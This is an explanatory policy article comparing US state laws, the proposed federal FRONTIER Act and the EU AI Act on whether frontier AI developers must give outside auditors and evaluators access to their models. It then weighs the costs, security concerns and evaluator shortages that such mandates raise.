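State laws on frontier AI can require a developer to give outsiders access to a model, to disclose whether outsiders tested it, or to pay for an audit. A disclosure law does not itself require outside testing, so a developer can comply by reporting that nobody outside the company tested its model.

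California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is mainly a disclosure law. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than a set amount of computing power must publish a safety framework, including how they approach using third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also report how far outside evaluators were involved, but the law doesn't require them to use any. An earlier draft would have required annual audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement.

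SB 53's most important provision for voluntary promises may be its requirement that large developers comply with the frameworks they publish. It also bans materially false or misleading statements about whether they have done so. A developer whose framework says "outside experts will test our safeguards before every major release" therefore takes on a legal duty to let them. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation.

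But developers write their own frameworks and can change them. SB 53 requires them to publish a materially changed framework, with a justification, within 30 days. A company could still replace "will" with "may", as xAI and Google DeepMind did in their 2025 frameworks, but it would have to explain the change.

New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, largely follows California's approach and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It also requires large developers to publish and follow a framework and to disclose how far outsiders took part in their assessments. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Like SB 53, it doesn't entitle an evaluator to test a model.

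Illinois went further with SB 315, which requires annual outside audits from 2028. Developers will have to give auditors access, but that access doesn't extend to university researchers.

Two other California bills, in their 2025 versions, covered who checks AI models. SB 813 would have let the state designate private bodies to certify models. Certification was optional, but a certified developer would have gained some protection in lawsuits over injuries or property damage. AB 1405 would have made AI auditors enrol with the state before doing audits required by state law, and given the public a way to report misconduct. This could have made auditors more trustworthy, but the bill would not have required developers to hire them.

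The federal government may limit what states can do. A December 2025 executive order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws, and in July 2026 the FTC sought comments on a proposed statement that federal law overrides some of them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no such authority.

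### The FRONTIER Act

The main federal proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would require much more access than SB 53 does. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026. The July text contains two separate kinds of outside check.

The first is an annual audit of whether a developer follows its own safety framework. It applies to companies that, over the previous three years, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion developing AI. The auditor must get timely access to all the "materials, records, personnel, systems" and other information reasonably necessary for its work. This access is broader than what OpenAI's four assessors received in November. The audit would also check whether the company keeps its own rules, which Zvi Mowshowitz found missing from the assessors' work.

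The second check is on whether those rules are good enough. Companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire an "independent verification organization" licensed by the Commerce Department. At least every six months, the verifier would send a report to the government and the company at the same time. The report would have to describe any material limit on the verifier's access. For example, a verifier promised five days of access and given four would have to disclose the difference if it was material.

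A company that earned $3 billion and spent $4 billion on AI over the period would need the audit but not the licensed verifier. Breaking either set of duties could cost up to $1 million per violation per day, so a developer that denied its auditor access for 30 days could owe up to $30 million.

Developers would keep some control, including the choice of auditor or verifier, though neither an auditor nor a developer could have a financial interest in the other. The bill's definitions leave unclear whether this would rule out a consultancy that helps its clients adopt the developer's products. Developers could restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises. They could redact the published audit to protect trade secrets, security, or the workings of their safeguards, but would have to describe and justify each redaction. Under one clause, the government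 would receive a redacted copy of the audit, while another requires an unredacted copy of anything published with redactions. The second is much more useful because an official could check whether a company had hidden an embarrassing finding.

The bill gives independent researchers no comparable access. A member of the public could confidentially report a critical safety incident, but the official in charge must review developers' reports and only "may" review the public's. The bill also covers only catastrophic risk, which it defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, so it would not help the bias researcher from the earlier example.

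#### Will it pass?

LegiScan's *US HB9925*, a September copy of the bill's legislative record, shows it still in committee. The sponsors have since begun rewriting an important part. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office explains that the July version would stop states from imposing new duties on developers over risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, and names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. That version would have added federal audits but overridden the audit requirement Illinois already had.

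In a new summary released on 19 November, Trahan proposed letting more protective state laws remain in force. The full text was still unpublished ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Any bill that Congress hasn't passed expires when a new Congress begins in January 2027, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

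Its prospects have improved since July. OpenAI has supported mandatory independent audits, as CBS News reported in *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, and Democrats won both houses in November. But Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) wrote in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that it was unclear what form Congress's work on AI would take, and that states might move faster.

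### What the EU adds

The EU's AI Act applies across the bloc, whereas Britain's proposed bill never passed. The act's strictest rules for general-purpose AI cover models that pose "systemic risk". The act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act. Developers of these models must evaluate them, conduct and document adversarial testing, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The act doesn't require them to let an outside evaluator do the testing.

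The code of practice, which developers can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the act, sets out the details. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused. Under the code, signatories use independent evaluators as well as their own staff unless either the model is about as safe as, or safer than, one already assessed, or they can't find a qualified evaluator. Evaluators should get "appropriate" access, the vague term that Charnock and colleagues tried to define with their three access levels.

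After a model's release, the code comes closer than the American laws to helping independent researchers. Signatories agree to give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to their most capable versions, including reasoning traces and a version with few safeguards. They must publish their criteria for choosing among applicants, and they agree not to retaliate, legally or technically, against evaluators who test and publish responsibly. This is close to the safe harbour Longpre and colleagues proposed, but the developer still decides who meets its criteria, and the same exception for safer models applies.

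Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to enforce the act's rules on these models. It can demand documents, and it can evaluate a model itself if the documents aren't enough to judge compliance or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk. For an evaluation, it can appoint independent experts and request access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code. It can fine a developer that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

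An academic could gain access as one of those experts, but would be working on the Commission's question. The AI Act has no equivalent of Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, which lets researchers apply for platforms' data to study a question of their own.

| Rule | Main duty concerning outsiders | Who gets in? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Disclose the extent of outside evaluation and follow the published framework | Nobody, unless the framework promises it |
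| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same, from January 2027 | Nobody, unless the framework promises it |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Annual audits from 2028 | An auditor |
| California's SB 813, 2025 form | None; certification is optional | A certifier, if the developer applies |
| California's AB 1405, 2025 form | Auditors enrol with the state | Nobody |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | Annual audits, plus continuing assessment of the largest developers | Auditors and licensed verifiers |
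| EU AI Act | Give the Commission access when it lawfully demands it | The Commission and its experts |
| EU code of practice | Use outside evaluators, with exceptions | Evaluators the developer selects, including through applications |

### Should governments make access compulsory?

Security is the strongest objection to a mandate, which could force a developer to show sensitive material to people it wouldn't have chosen. To address this, the FRONTIER Act lets developers control how outsiders see the material, but a company could then ban so much copying and note-taking that the auditor can't do the job. The bill guards against this better for licensed verifiers, since restrictions on them must be "narrowly tailored", than for annual auditors, who don't have that protection.

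Some in the industry object to the cost, especially if every state has its own rules. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, argued at a December panel that inconsistent requirements would burden smaller businesses most (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His association estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue the association expects from faster adoption of AI, so the figure is almost no help in estimating what an audit costs.

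The concern about small companies is reasonable for AI laws in general, but weak against a rule that covers only companies that have spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years. If an annual audit cost $10 million, three years of audits would cost at most 3% of that spending. Charnock and colleagues add that companies already commission outside assessments that no law requires, which suggests that the benefits may outweigh the burdens. But companies choose the assessments they find most useful, so this doesn't prove that deeper access would be worth its cost to them. A mandate would at least require their competitors to bear the cost too.

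Others worry that legislators will write a bad test into law. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that developed the verification model behind the FRONTIER Act, argues that the bill avoids this by licensing competing verifiers, which can improve their methods and can lose their licences if their work fails. This is a good answer to rigid tests, but developers could favour the most lenient verifier, much as bond issuers could shop around for a generous credit rating. The government would have to notice the leniency and revoke the verifier's licence.

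The bill's flexible standard is hard to enforce because verifiers must judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two competent teams could agree that a model has a one in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster but disagree about whether its medical benefits justify that risk. A developer could dispute almost any conclusion. An access duty is easier to enforce because a court can establish whether the auditor received the records without deciding whether the model is safe.

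The shortage of evaluators is harder to answer. If every large developer suddenly needed an audit, some would probably hire firms that could check paperwork but not test a model. A legal requirement could attract more people to the field by creating steady demand, but training them would take years.

Legislators can allow for this by starting gradually. Illinois's audits don't begin until 2028. Under the FRONTIER Act, the largest developers would have at least a year after the government licensed a verifier with capacity to take on work. But the annual compliance audits could begin a year after the bill became law, even if too few auditors were ready. Starting with compliance audits is sensible because checking whether a company followed its own procedures takes less specialised skill than judging whether a model could help build a weapon, provided nobody mistakes these audits for a test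 of the model.
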